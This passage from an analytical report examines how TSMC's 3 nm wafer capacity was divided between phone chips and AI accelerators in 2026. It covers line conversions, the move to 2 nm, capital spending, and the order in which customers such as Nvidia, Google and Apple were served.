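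The number of GPUs is surprisingly low. In the 25 percent case, 109,000 wafers produce 0.7 million Rubins, or about 6.4 per wafer. (The 5 percent case gives 4.6, but its total of 0.1 million is rounded so heavily that the actual ratio could easily be the same.) A wafer holds about 60 dies of the maximum size, and a Rubin GPU uses two, so a wafer has room for about 30 GPUs. At Epoch AI's yields for dies and packages, it should produce 14 to 24. The 6.4 from Chiam and colleagues is less than half the low end of that range.

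Neither they nor Patel explain the gap. Low yields could explain it only if nearly four fifths of the GPUs failed, which is hard to believe for a process in its fourth year on the market. More likely, they are also counting the other N3 chips in a Rubin system. Patel says the GPU and most of Nvidia's CPUs, switches and network cards will be on 3 nm by the end of 2026.

Patel's conversion of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt supports this. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, those wafers make about 350,000 GPUs, which leaves about 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling, a plausible amount. At 20 GPUs per wafer, they would make 1.1 million GPUs, leaving 0.9 kilowatts for each, which is less than a Blackwell GPU alone draws. But the conversion and the 6.4 figure come from the same firm, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

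The TPU figures also fit this explanation. Both cases give about 14 TPU v7s per wafer. The TPU v7 also has two large dies, and 14 is close to the low end of what die area allows for such a chip. Google links its TPUs to each other largely without the switch chips that Nvidia uses. But the other chips may not fully explain the low count for Rubin. Nvidia pairs one Vera CPU with every two GPUs. If each Vera used a die of the maximum size, the count would drop only from 20 GPUs per wafer to 16. For it to drop to 6.4, the CPUs, switches and other chips would together have to use more silicon than the GPUs. Chiam and colleagues may also have assumed low yields for Rubin's first year.

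If TSMC used the 109,000 wafers only for GPU dies, it could make 1.6 to 2.6 million Rubins instead of 0.7 million, but Nvidia would have to get the CPUs and switches for them elsewhere. For complete systems, 0.7 million is the safer estimate.

Reallocating a quarter of all N3 phone wafers would add two gigawatts, about a tenth of the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected American data centres alone to add in 2026, and a smaller fraction of the world total. Much of it would arrive too late for 2026. Turning finished logic wafers into accelerators takes about 16 weeks, so wafers that TSMC completed after early September would reach customers in 2027. Each N3 wafer would also need about three wafers of DRAM, as well as packaging capacity.

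### Phone sales and phone orders in 2026

At the beginning of 2026, phone companies weren't planning to give up any wafers. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had based their orders on a rise of a few percent in phone sales, according to Chiam and colleagues. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and Chiam and colleagues already saw signs that sales would fall by a little over 10 percent. Patel expected a larger drop, from about 1.1 billion phones a year to 800 million.

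Smartphone shipments fell 6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 20 percent in the third, compared with a year earlier, according to estimates from the research firm Omdia in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* (2026). Rojas's *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research also estimated a 20 percent drop for the third quarter. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 255.3 million and forecast no recovery before 2028. The third-quarter decline was steeper than Chiam and colleagues had expected for the year, but shipments stayed above the average of 200 million a quarter implied by Patel's forecast of 800 million phones a year.

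A fall of a fifth in phone sales frees less than a fifth of the N3 phone wafers, because cheap phones don't use N3. Omdia found that phone makers had cut back on low-margin models, and Patel had said in March that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range phones. Counterpoint found that only Apple and Samsung, which sell most of the expensive phones, gained market share. Omdia put their combined share at 45 percent, which equals 36 percent of the market before it shrank by a fifth. Unless their share in 2025 was much higher than 36 percent, they sold nearly as many phones as before.

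TSMC's results show that its phone business suffered little. The figures for 2025 come from TSMC (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, and those for 2026 come from TSMC's July call and the October call transcript that 张 published. Smartphone revenue in dollars is the first row multiplied by the second.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
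| Smartphone share of revenue | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| Smartphone revenue | $9.9 billion | $8.8 billion | $9.8 billion |
| N2 share of wafer revenue | none | 3% | 8% |
| N3 share of wafer revenue | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 share of wafer revenue | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| N7 share of wafer revenue | 14% | 11% | 10% |

TSMC's smartphone revenue hardly changed in a year when phone sales fell by a fifth. Smartphones' share of its total revenue dropped from 30 to 21 percent because the rest of the business grew fast. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) reports that analysts attributed the record quarter partly to rising smartphone-related orders.

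However, some of that revenue now comes from a different node, N2, which brought in nothing in the third quarter of 2025 and $3 billion to $3.7 billion a year later. (This is a range because TSMC reports each node's share of wafer revenue, which is somewhat lower than total revenue.) Patel expected Apple to take the majority of N2 wafers in 2026. If phone chips made up half of N2 revenue in the third quarter, phone companies spent about $8 billion on chips from 3 nm and older lines, down 16 to 20 percent from $9.9 billion a year earlier. The drop would be larger if Apple took more of N2.

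AI designers probably got much of the N3 capacity that phone companies released. In September Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3 nm capacity. But this released capacity wasn't the main source of AI's growth on the node. N3 revenue roughly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, an increase of $6 billion to $8 billion. Even if the whole drop in phone spending on older lines was at N3, it would account for only about a fifth of the spending that other customers added there. The rest came from a larger supply of N3 wafers and any increase in their price.

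### How much phone and PC companies have left to give

Phone chips still brought in a fifth of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. Patel claimed in March that it was "sort of impossible" for any more capacity to shift from phones and PCs to AI. His reason was that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, but the largest customer can leave a lot of capacity for others. The headroom formula is a better test of how much more can shift.

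| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of N3 output | 60% | 86% |
| AI's supply if all other users gave up their N3 wafers | ×1.67 | ×1.16 |
| The same gain in months of growth at 2.5-fold a year | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| AI's supply if they gave up a quarter | ×1.17 | ×1.04 |

The claim is too strong for 2026. Reallocating all of the other users' wafers would have raised the supply of N3 chips for AI by two thirds, and reallocating a quarter of them would have raised it by 17 percent. The claim is about right for 2027 if AI does reach 86 percent of N3 wafers, because reallocating a quarter of the rest would then add only 4 percent, or about two weeks of growth.

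The figures for 2026 are upper limits, partly because of PC and server chips. If N3 output is about 1.6 million wafers, AI chips leave 640,000. Phone chips use 437,000 of those, and CPUs use most of the remaining 200,000 or so. Some of those CPUs go into ordinary servers, and AI is increasing demand for them. Wei told analysts in July that AI agents had revived the role of CPUs in data centres, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance the wafers for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Taking wafers from server CPUs to make more GPUs could therefore leave AI companies short of CPUs.

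PC chips are easier to give up in principle, but there is little evidence of how many N3 wafers PC companies released in 2026. TSMC doesn't report PC revenue separately but includes it in high-performance computing, along with AI accelerators and, as Tom's Hardware notes, game consoles. Revenue in that category grew 22 percent from the second quarter to the third. In June, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported Wei's view that PC makers might cope with the memory shortage by using less memory and lowering specifications. That would save DRAM, but it wouldn't necessarily free any logic wafers, because a PC with less memory still needs a processor.

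### Phones on 2 nm

The phone industry's share of N3 is expected to fall partly because phone companies are moving to N2. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has a 2 nm processor, the A20 Pro (권, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*). Chiam and colleagues say that phone companies had planned to move anyway, but that the shortage of N3 wafers is making them move sooner. TSMC began volume production at N2 in the last quarter of 2025 and expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027.

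Phone companies can move to wafers from the new N2 fabs and leave their N3 wafers to AI. This is the easiest kind of reallocation for AI designers because it doesn't require anyone to make fewer phones, but the extra capacity still comes from new fabs. A forecast that counts both the vacated N3 lines and all of the new N2 lines as AI capacity is too high, because phone chips use some of the N2 capacity.

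The move also means that counting only N3 understates the headroom in 2027. Patel expected Apple to take close to half of N2 that year. If N2 output were half as large as N3 output and AI used a quarter of it (both numbers are invented), AI's share of the two nodes together would be 66 percent, and its supply could rise by a factor of 1.5, instead of 1.16 for N3 alone. Phone companies would still have plenty of advanced wafers, but they would be on N2, which few accelerators can use.

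AI chip designers can't simply follow them to N2. It uses a new type of transistor, the nanosheet, so Nvidia would have to redesign an N3 chip such as Rubin, which would probably take a year or more. Moving a design between closely related processes can be much easier. Wei said in July that the design rules of A13, due in 2029, are backward compatible with those of A14, due in 2028, so customers can carry their work over. N3 and N2 aren't related in this way. When the interviewer asked whether TSMC could take N2 capacity away from Apple if Nvidia, Amazon and Google offered enough money, Patel answered that those three companies' 2 nm designs were still more than a year off.

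Large dies are also a problem on a young process. Patel said in March that 2 nm was "only capable of mobile chips today". AMD is a partial exception, putting the MI400's compute dies on N2 but leaving other dies in the package on N3, which limits how much N2 silicon it needs. Patel called this a big risk that could delay the product. AI chips may come before phone chips on the next process, A16, a variant of N2, since Patel expects its first customer to be an AI company rather than Apple.

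Phone chips can move from N3 to N2 to make room for accelerators, but the reverse won't work until more accelerator designs are ready for N2. A phone company that can't get enough N3 wafers can move its next processor to N2 or, as Chiam and colleagues note, keep selling its current models for longer. Nvidia can't put Rubin on N2, and its main alternative is to make more Blackwell GPUs at 5 nm.

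## Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm

TSMC can also add 3 nm capacity for chips like Rubin by converting 5 nm lines, which it began to do long before the 2026 shortage. In January 2024 its managers told analysts that 5 nm tools could support some of its 3 nm capacity and so make better use of its capital, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2023 Earnings Call*. Each converted line makes fewer 5 nm wafers, so conversion adds little or nothing to the total supply of advanced logic. But it lets TSMC make more of the wafers that the new accelerators need, without constructing a new building.

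### What conversion involves

TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes both use FinFET transistors and EUV lithography, so a 5 nm line already has most of the machines needed for 3 nm. Saleem's *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines* says that 80 to 90 percent of the equipment on lines running 4 nm, a variant of 5 nm, can be reused, and that conversion takes 6 to 12 months. These figures come from a Taiwanese press report. On its earnings calls, TSMC mentions converting "5-nanometer tools" but gives no percentage.

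The 5 nm and 3 nm processes can probably use the same EUV machines and most of the same equipment for depositing films, etching them and polishing the wafer. Because 3 nm chips have finer features and take more steps, TSMC has to upgrade or replace some etching, deposition and inspection tools and add more of others. Every wafer goes through every step, so a line with 90 percent of its tools in place can't finish any 3 nm wafers by itself until the rest arrive.

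Once they do, the busiest group of tools sets the output of the whole line:

wafers a month = tools × hours run a month × wafers an hour ÷ passes per wafer

Suppose the EUV machines on a 5 nm line can handle 30,000 wafers a month at 15 exposures per wafer, and the 3 nm process needs 20 exposures per wafer (all invented numbers). The same machines could then handle only 22,500 wafers a month, and TSMC would need a third more of them to get back to 30,000. Converting a line therefore usually reduces the number of wafers it can make, unless TSMC adds machines.

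After installing the tools, engineers run test wafers and adjust each step until the dies match those from existing 3 nm lines. Customers normally check chips from a new line before accepting them. In the meantime, the factory sells few or no wafers from the line. A line that would otherwise have made 25,000 wafers a month loses 150,000 to 300,000 wafers of output over 6 to 12 months. A line that would have been idle loses none, so conversion costs much less when demand for 5 nm chips slumps.

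TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that he expected conversion to lower the company's gross margin by 1 to 2 percentage points in the second half of that year. On revenue of $20 billion a quarter, roughly what TSMC was forecasting at the time, conversion would cost $200 million to $400 million a quarter.

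Conversion can also hurt AI companies, at least at first. If TSMC converted a 5 nm line that was making Blackwell GPUs, it would produce fewer accelerators for 6 to 12 months and more only afterwards. The best lines to convert are those whose 5 nm wafers would not have gone to AI companies.

### The wafers that Qualcomm and MediaTek gave up

Falling sales of cheaper phones created some lines like that in 2026. Saleem reports that Qualcomm and MediaTek cut their 4 nm production by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, enough for 15 to 20 million phone chips. That comes to about 700 chips per wafer, or roughly 100 square millimetres of silicon per chip, a plausible size for a phone processor.

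Neither Saleem nor Digital Citizen's *AMD gains extra TSMC capacity as smartphone chip demand slows*, which gives the same figures, says whether the cut is monthly or a total. Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's 5 nm output in late 2025 comes to 192,000 wafers a month. The phone companies gave up 10 to 16 percent of that output if the cut is monthly, or about 1 percent of a year's output if it is a total.

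A monthly cut would mean 45 to 60 million fewer phone chips a quarter. That looks high, because IDC's figures put third-quarter phone shipments about 72 million lower than a year earlier, and much of that drop must have been in phones with older chips or chips from other suppliers. A monthly cut is still possible, especially if Qualcomm and MediaTek were also running down their stocks.

TSMC's results don't show a drop that large either. Its 5 nm revenue was roughly $12.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.3 billion in the second and $13.1 billion in the third, estimated by multiplying total revenue by the node's share of wafer revenue. So either the cut was small, other customers bought the wafers, or higher prices made up for lower volume.

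AMD was apparently one of those other customers, and according to Digital Citizen it used some of the freed capacity for server CPUs, including its older Genoa family. This is ordinary reallocation on a running line, and AMD could start quickly because it already had designs for the node. The evidence is thin, though. Digital Citizen cites a remark by Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, that first-quarter growth came more from the number of chips sold, but TSMC must have started most of the wafers for those chips in 2025.

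It isn't clear why Nvidia didn't take all of the wafers for Blackwell. One possible reason is the shortage of CoWoS packaging and HBM, neither of which an ordinary server CPU needs.

Saleem reports that TSMC is converting idle 4 nm capacity to 3 nm. How much this could add for AI depends almost entirely on whether the reported 20,000 to 30,000 wafers are a monthly figure or a total, which is not stated. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. If the lines made as many wafers after conversion and all of them went to AI, a monthly figure would mean enough for 4.4 to 6.5 gigawatts a year, while a total would mean enough for about half a gigawatt, once. Both are upper limits, since AMD took some of the wafers and a converted line usually makes fewer than before.

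### How fast 3 nm capacity grew

TSMC doesn't publish its 3 nm capacity, so the best recent figures come from reports based on its suppliers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwan's United Daily News on plans that TSMC shared with suppliers, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gives a figure for the second quarter.

| Date | 3 nm capacity, wafers a month | Source |
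|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 정 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 180,000 | 정 |
| Mid-2027 (forecast) | 210,000 | 정 |

The first figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. If the later figures are also right and the lines ran full, TSMC made nearly 2 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, up from an annual rate of 1.6 million in late 2025.

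Monthly 3 nm capacity was due to grow by 50,000 to 60,000 wafers during 2026. The first of the additional 3 nm fabs that TSMC announced that year doesn't begin volume production until 2027, so the increase must have come from converted lines, new tools in existing buildings, and higher productivity. The sources don't show how much came from conversion.

Most of the increase had also arrived by the second quarter. A conversion takes at least six months, so the lines that phone companies left idle in 2026 can't have contributed much. Earlier conversions are a more likely source. If TSMC began converting the idle lines around the middle of 2026, they would start making 3 nm wafers between the end of the year and mid-2027. The first new fab in Tainan should open in the same period, so it will be just as hard to tell how much of the next 30,000 wafers a month comes from conversions and how much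 from the new fab.

Counting the two nodes together avoids the problem, because a converted line then doesn't appear as growth. An analyst on TSMC's July call recalled a company chart in which the combined capacity of N3 and N5 grew 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate it roughly triples in five years, so TSMC had planned to add a lot of new capacity on top of any conversion. Wei replied that the figure was now "bigger".

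### More wafers from the same tools

Revenue from 3 nm wafers grew faster than the capacity shown in these figures. By the same rough method as before, it rose about 70 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026. Capacity was due to grow about 44 percent over the whole year, and TechNode reports a planned price rise of up to 15 percent. Even if both had taken full effect by the third quarter, they would have raised revenue by about 66 percent. A change in the mix of customers could explain the rest, or the capacity figures could be too low. TSMC may also have been running its lines above their rated capacity.

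Chiam and colleagues expected utilisation at 3 nm to exceed 100 percent in the second half of 2026. A fab can exceed its rated capacity because the rating allows for maintenance, breakdowns and time that tools spend waiting for wafers. It can do so by shortening maintenance, cutting waiting time or making each step faster. The gain is limited because a tool that runs too long without maintenance breaks down or damages wafers. At 105 percent utilisation, lines rated at 180,000 wafers a month would produce an extra 9,000 a month.

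TSMC is also moving some process steps to other fabs, according to Chiam and colleagues. The upper layers of wiring in a 3 nm chip are much coarser than the transistors, so tools from an older node can make some of them. The wafer leaves the 3 nm line for those steps and either returns or finishes elsewhere. If each wafer makes 20 passes through the busiest tools and another fab takes over one of those passes, the line can process about 5 percent more wafers. Moving a step does not increase output if the tools it uses already have spare capacity.

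This is probably part of what Wei means by "flexible capacity support" among the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. It lets TSMC use idle 5 nm tools without a full conversion, although engineers still have to check that the two fabs' work matches. The distance between fabs should be a small problem, at least in Tainan, where TSMC has its main 3 nm base and was converting 5 nm tools in April 2026.

### Why new fabs come slowly

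All of these methods are attractive because TSMC lacks room for more tools. The tools have to stand in a cleanroom, with filtered air, floors that don't vibrate, and supplies of very pure water and gases. TSMC can't install them until the building is ready. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said there were "no shortcuts" around the two to three years it takes to build a fab and the one to two years it takes to ramp up production.

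At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, for example, builders had put up the last steel beam by April 2024, and TSMC scheduled volume production for 2028. TSMC later brought the date forward, but the fab will still open more than three years after that beam went up. The table gives the latest dates for 3 nm fabs, from the October 2026 call transcript that 张 published.

| 3 nm fab | Start of volume production | Earlier announcements |
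|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 | Same date in April 2026 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | 2028, then second half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 | New in October 2026 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | Same date in April 2026 |

TSMC had probably started building the two Tainan fabs, or at least prepared the sites, before it told investors that they would make 3 nm chips. That would explain why it announced the first only 9 to 14 months before its planned opening and the second 15 to 20 months before, when Wei's estimate was two to three years. Wei also estimates that a fab takes one to two years to go from the start of volume production to full output, so the Japanese fab may not reach that level until 2029 or 2030.

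TSMC is looking for space elsewhere too. Wei said in April that TSMC would wind down two old fabs, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch, and use the space to support leading-edge products, which could include packaging as well as wafer production. In October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. TSMC would insist on running any such fab itself.

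Tools are the other source of delay. In June, Wang reports, Wei said equipment for advanced chips was in short supply because toolmakers couldn't get enough components. Six weeks later, Huang told analysts that TSMC did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. The remarks are compatible because TSMC orders tools well in advance. It can probably get the tools for the fabs it has already planned but would struggle to get many more at short notice.

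### TSMC's investment before the shortage

The 3 nm shortage of 2026 goes back to decisions TSMC made two to five years earlier, when it was cutting back after a downturn. The *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) describes falling revenue and lower utilisation as customers used up their stocks of chips. TSMC shipped 12.0 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2023, down from 15.3 million in 2022, and its net income fell 18 percent, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024).

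In remarks that TechNews reproduces, TSMC told investors that its capital spending for 2023 would be about $32 billion and called its planning "disciplined". It budgeted $28 billion to $32 billion for 2024, and spent a total of $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. An analyst on the April 2026 call recalled that TSMC had announced a three-year plan of $100 billion in 2021, so the AI boom had hardly changed the scale of its spending.

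| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2023 (forecast) | about $32 billion |
| 2024 (budget) | $28–32 billion |
| 2025 (remainder of the $101 billion) | about $37–41 billion |
| 2026 (budget, July) | $60–64 billion |

In April 2024 TSMC forecast that revenue from AI processors for servers would grow 50 percent a year for five years. By January 2026 it was forecasting a rate in the middle to high fifties, and in July Wei said that growth would be stronger still. Over five years, growth of 50 percent a year multiplies revenue by 7.6, and growth of 57 percent multiplies it by 9.5, which is a quarter more. A fab started at the time of the first forecast would have opened in 2026 or 2027, so TSMC couldn't correct the error in time.

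A TSMC policy also made the 3 nm shortage worse. Wei said in April 2026 that the company historically adds no capacity to a node once it reaches its target. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for the newest node, which has to be close to its research teams, and expects customers to move to that node. This works well when phone makers are the first to adopt each new process. In 2026, however, accelerators moved to 3 nm just as TSMC was using its new buildings for 2 nm, and it had to make an exception and add 3 nm capacity.

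Chiam and colleagues wrote that the surge in demand caught TSMC "flat-footed", but its caution was defensible. An empty line costs nearly as much as a full one because most of a fab's costs are fixed, and orders had fallen quickly as recently as 2023. Customers' forecasts are also a poor guide, even when they are honest. If three AI companies each plan to win half of the same market, their orders add up to 150 percent of it. As Wei put it in July, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

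The argument is stronger for TSMC than for its customers, because TSMC would lose money on an empty fab, while a shortage mainly hurts the companies that can't get chips. TSMC's gross margin rose from 54.1 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 67.7 percent three years later. The main risk for TSMC is that a long shortage drives customers to Samsung or Intel, as analysts suggested on the April and July calls. Wei answered in April that TSMC plans capacity around its customers' demand, not its competitors.

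TSMC had changed course by 2026, when it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. It kept that range in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Wei attributed the increase first to demand and second to higher tool prices, so some of the added money buys no extra capacity. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach the range, more than in any of the first three.

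TSMC hasn't given a budget figure for 2027. Analysts expect about $75 billion on average, according to 张, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts in July that he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then. The 2026 budget is nearly twice the yearly average for 2023 to 2025, so a fall in orders like the one in 2023 would leave TSMC with far more idle equipment than it had then.

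## Google's late request for wafers, and who TSMC serves first

TSMC's new 3 nm fabs will open too late to add wafers in 2026, so an AI company that wanted many more that year could get them only if TSMC took them from another customer. In late 2025, Google had plenty of money and a TPU design already running on the 3 nm lines, but it had reserved too few wafers. According to Patel, when Google asked for more, TSMC replied that it had sold out for 2026 and could find perhaps another 5 to 10 percent.

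### Google's requests in 2025

Patel dates the first requests to early in the third quarter of 2025. Over about six weeks, his firm's data showed planned TPU output going up several times, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was buying a million TPU v7s. Two leading members of Anthropic's computing team had come from Google, and Patel thinks they saw the coming shortage before Google's managers did.

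TSMC seems to have met those first requests. Then Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and its Gemini 3 model attracted many new users, and Google's leaders decided they had to double the company's computing capacity roughly every six months. By the time they asked TSMC for still more wafers, other customers had reserved almost all of its production for 2026.

Patel, an analyst, inferred this account from wafer orders and data-centre contracts. He calls it "the narrative I've spun myself" and doesn't name anyone who heard TSMC's reply. He doesn't say what the 5 to 10 percent refers to. If it is a percentage of Google's existing order, and that order was for about 3 million TPUs, TSMC was offering enough wafers for another 150,000 to 300,000. At 14 TPUs per wafer, the ratio in Chiam and colleagues' estimates, making those would take 11,000 to 21,000 wafers, or 2.5 to 5 percent of what phone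 makers were due to use at 3 nm in 2026.

The refusal hurt Google more than it reduced the world's supply of accelerators, because Nvidia had already reserved much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity for 2026 for its own AI chips. Patel says Google had to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Extra wafers for Google would have raised the total supply only if TSMC had taken them from phones, PCs or other products outside AI.

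### Wafers or packaging

Other reports agree that Google couldn't get all the TPUs it wanted, but they mostly blame packaging. *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* (Duprey, 2026) says that Google reportedly cut its 2026 production target from 4 million TPUs to 3 million because Nvidia had secured over half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity through 2027. The Korea Economic Daily had reported the cut. *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production* (Liu and Chen, December 2025) names memory as a second limit. Wccftech reports that CoWoS limits also led Fubon Research to forecast fewer TPUs than most analysts did.

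Patel could still be right about the wafers. TSMC plans packaging and wafers together, so a customer that reserved too little of one had probably reserved too little of the other. His account is also consistent with the numbers. If Google's original order was enough for 2.8 million TPUs, another 5 to 10 percent would have brought it to about 3 million, still far short of 4 million. But no report makes this connection, and Google's next move suggests the shortage was in packaging. *Google to produce 3 million TPUs using Intel packaging*, from Herald Business, describes an order that makes little sense unless Google expected to have the dies.

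Google did much better when it gave more notice. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that Broadcom and MediaTek, which both work on TPUs for Google, were reserving more wafers, and that TPU output should reach 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Going from 3 million to 5 million is a 67 percent increase, compared with the 5 to 10 percent TSMC could offer at short notice.

The evidence for Nvidia's early commitments is better. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had been planning with its manufacturing, memory and packaging suppliers "for many years", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects 'AI Bubble' After Record Q3 Results*. But Nvidia was also still adding to its orders. Alpha Spread reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose 63 percent in the quarter to October 2025, roughly when Google was making its first requests.

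### Forecasts, orders and prepayments

A chip designer usually starts by giving the foundry a forecast of the wafers it will need. A forecast commits the designer to little, and the foundry can discount it. A firm purchase order is stronger, especially if it is non-cancellable and non-returnable, because the designer then has to pay for the wafers even if it loses its own customers. The designer can also pay a deposit, or pay in advance for the equipment that will make its wafers. The longest agreements are purchase commitments lasting several years. Each step moves more of the risk of an empty fab from the foundry to the customer. Patel says Nvidia offered non-cancellable orders, and possibly deposits, much earlier than Google or Amazon did.

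Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments have grown fast. They stood at $279 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, according to its quarterly report (NVIDIA, 2026). The company expected $92 billion to fall due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that, and the remaining $12 billion later. By November the total had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*.

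These sums can't be converted into wafers, because the filing describes them as mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities and doesn't give TSMC's share. Some of the agreements also let Nvidia cancel, reschedule or adjust before it places a firm order, though changes may cost it money. The products Nvidia sold in the quarter to July cost it $24 billion, so the $92 billion due within about six months is nearly twice what it would spend at that rate. Some of that money is presumably for products it will sell later.

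Committing to buy too much is expensive. In the first half of fiscal 2026, which ended in July 2025, Nvidia took $3.1 billion in charges for purchase obligations that exceeded its needs. Most of this was probably for H20s it couldn't sell in China. In the same period a year later, the charges were $501 million.

Apple used to be the customer with the largest purchase commitments. *Apple-TSMC*, a SemiAnalysis report by Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), puts Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations at $8.7 billion in 2010, $71 billion in 2022 and $56.2 billion in 2025. These cover all the manufacturing that Apple buys, and it spent only about $24 billion at TSMC in 2025. Nvidia's commitments in July 2026 were five times Apple's 2025 figure. This comparison overstates Nvidia's lead because Nvidia's total covers several years and includes agreements it can still change, but the part due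 by January 2027 is larger than Apple's total.

### What TSMC can take back

TSMC has the most freedom to reallocate capacity before an order is firm, when it can promise a customer less than the customer asked for. After that, the contract protects the order unless the customer agrees to reduce it. Once production starts, TSMC can't switch a wafer from one chip to another, such as from iPhone processors to TPUs, because every layer carries the pattern of one particular chip.

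This leaves the wafers that customers order but turn out not to need. Apple, for example, usually cancels about 10 percent of the wafers it orders, Patel says. Assuming Apple accounts for half of the 437,000 phone wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected at 3 nm in 2026, it would cancel about 22,000 wafers, enough for 300,000 TPUs. That is about the most that TSMC could have been offering Google.

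If TSMC waits for Apple to cut its order, the wafers become available late in the year. Patel suggests that TSMC could instead estimate what Apple really needs and promise only that much. Apple would then have no reserve if a new iPhone sold better than expected. TSMC may also already count on the usual cut and have promised the same wafers to another customer, as airlines do with seats. In that case, those wafers can't supply additional AI chips.

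### Server processors, accelerators and phones

Patel says TSMC earns higher margins on AI and other high-performance chips than on phone chips, because its lead over competitors is greater there. Accelerators also have larger dies and more complex packaging, so TSMC can charge more for each one. Chiam and colleagues note that accelerators have brought most of TSMC's recent growth. TSMC can also see demand further ahead because the large AI developers have multi-year contracts for computing power. Chiam and colleagues say AI companies therefore received "clear priority over consumer electronics" in 2026.

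But Patel also claims that TSMC prefers to give wafers to server CPUs over AI chips. Amazon designs a server CPU, Graviton, and an AI accelerator, Trainium, which both use 3 nm. Patel says TSMC is "much more excited" about Graviton, and likewise prefers AMD's CPUs to its GPUs. Demand for CPUs has grown slowly and steadily, so a cautious manufacturer supplies them first and gives the remaining wafers to AI chips, where demand is growing faster but orders could collapse.

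The two claims are compatible because Chiam and colleagues compare AI companies with phone and PC makers, while Patel compares two kinds of data-centre chip. Together, the claims imply that TSMC serves server CPUs first, accelerators second, and phones and PCs last. However, both claims come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently supports the other.

TSMC may not follow this order strictly. Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit received more 3 nm capacity in 2026 after it sent more AI chip designs to be manufactured, so it seems to have got those wafers because of its accelerators. CPUs are also becoming a weaker protection against a fall in AI spending, because some CPU orders would fall with it. NVIDIA said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, that AI agents were accelerating demand for data-centre CPUs, and that it expected its own CPU revenue to more than double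 in the next fiscal year.

Nvidia is the largest exception, since it sells mostly accelerators and still gets the majority of the supply, according to Patel. He attributes this to Nvidia's early commitments and to delays at Google and Amazon, where at least one chip slipped by a couple of quarters. TSMC also asks memory and circuit board makers whether they have enough for the systems a customer plans to build. Nvidia had already secured memory, so TSMC could expect its dies to end up in finished products, while a customer without memory might leave them in storage. An early commitment for one component therefore helps a designer get the others, which makes it harder for a latecomer to catch up by ordering more wafers.

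### Apple's declining weight

In 2013 TSMC committed $10 billion to new capacity, expecting Apple to fill it. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's spending at TSMC then grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Apple bought more than half of the early output of each new node, which paid for the months when yields were still low. TSMC also knew Apple's orders up to three years ahead, so it could build fabs with little risk of leaving them empty.

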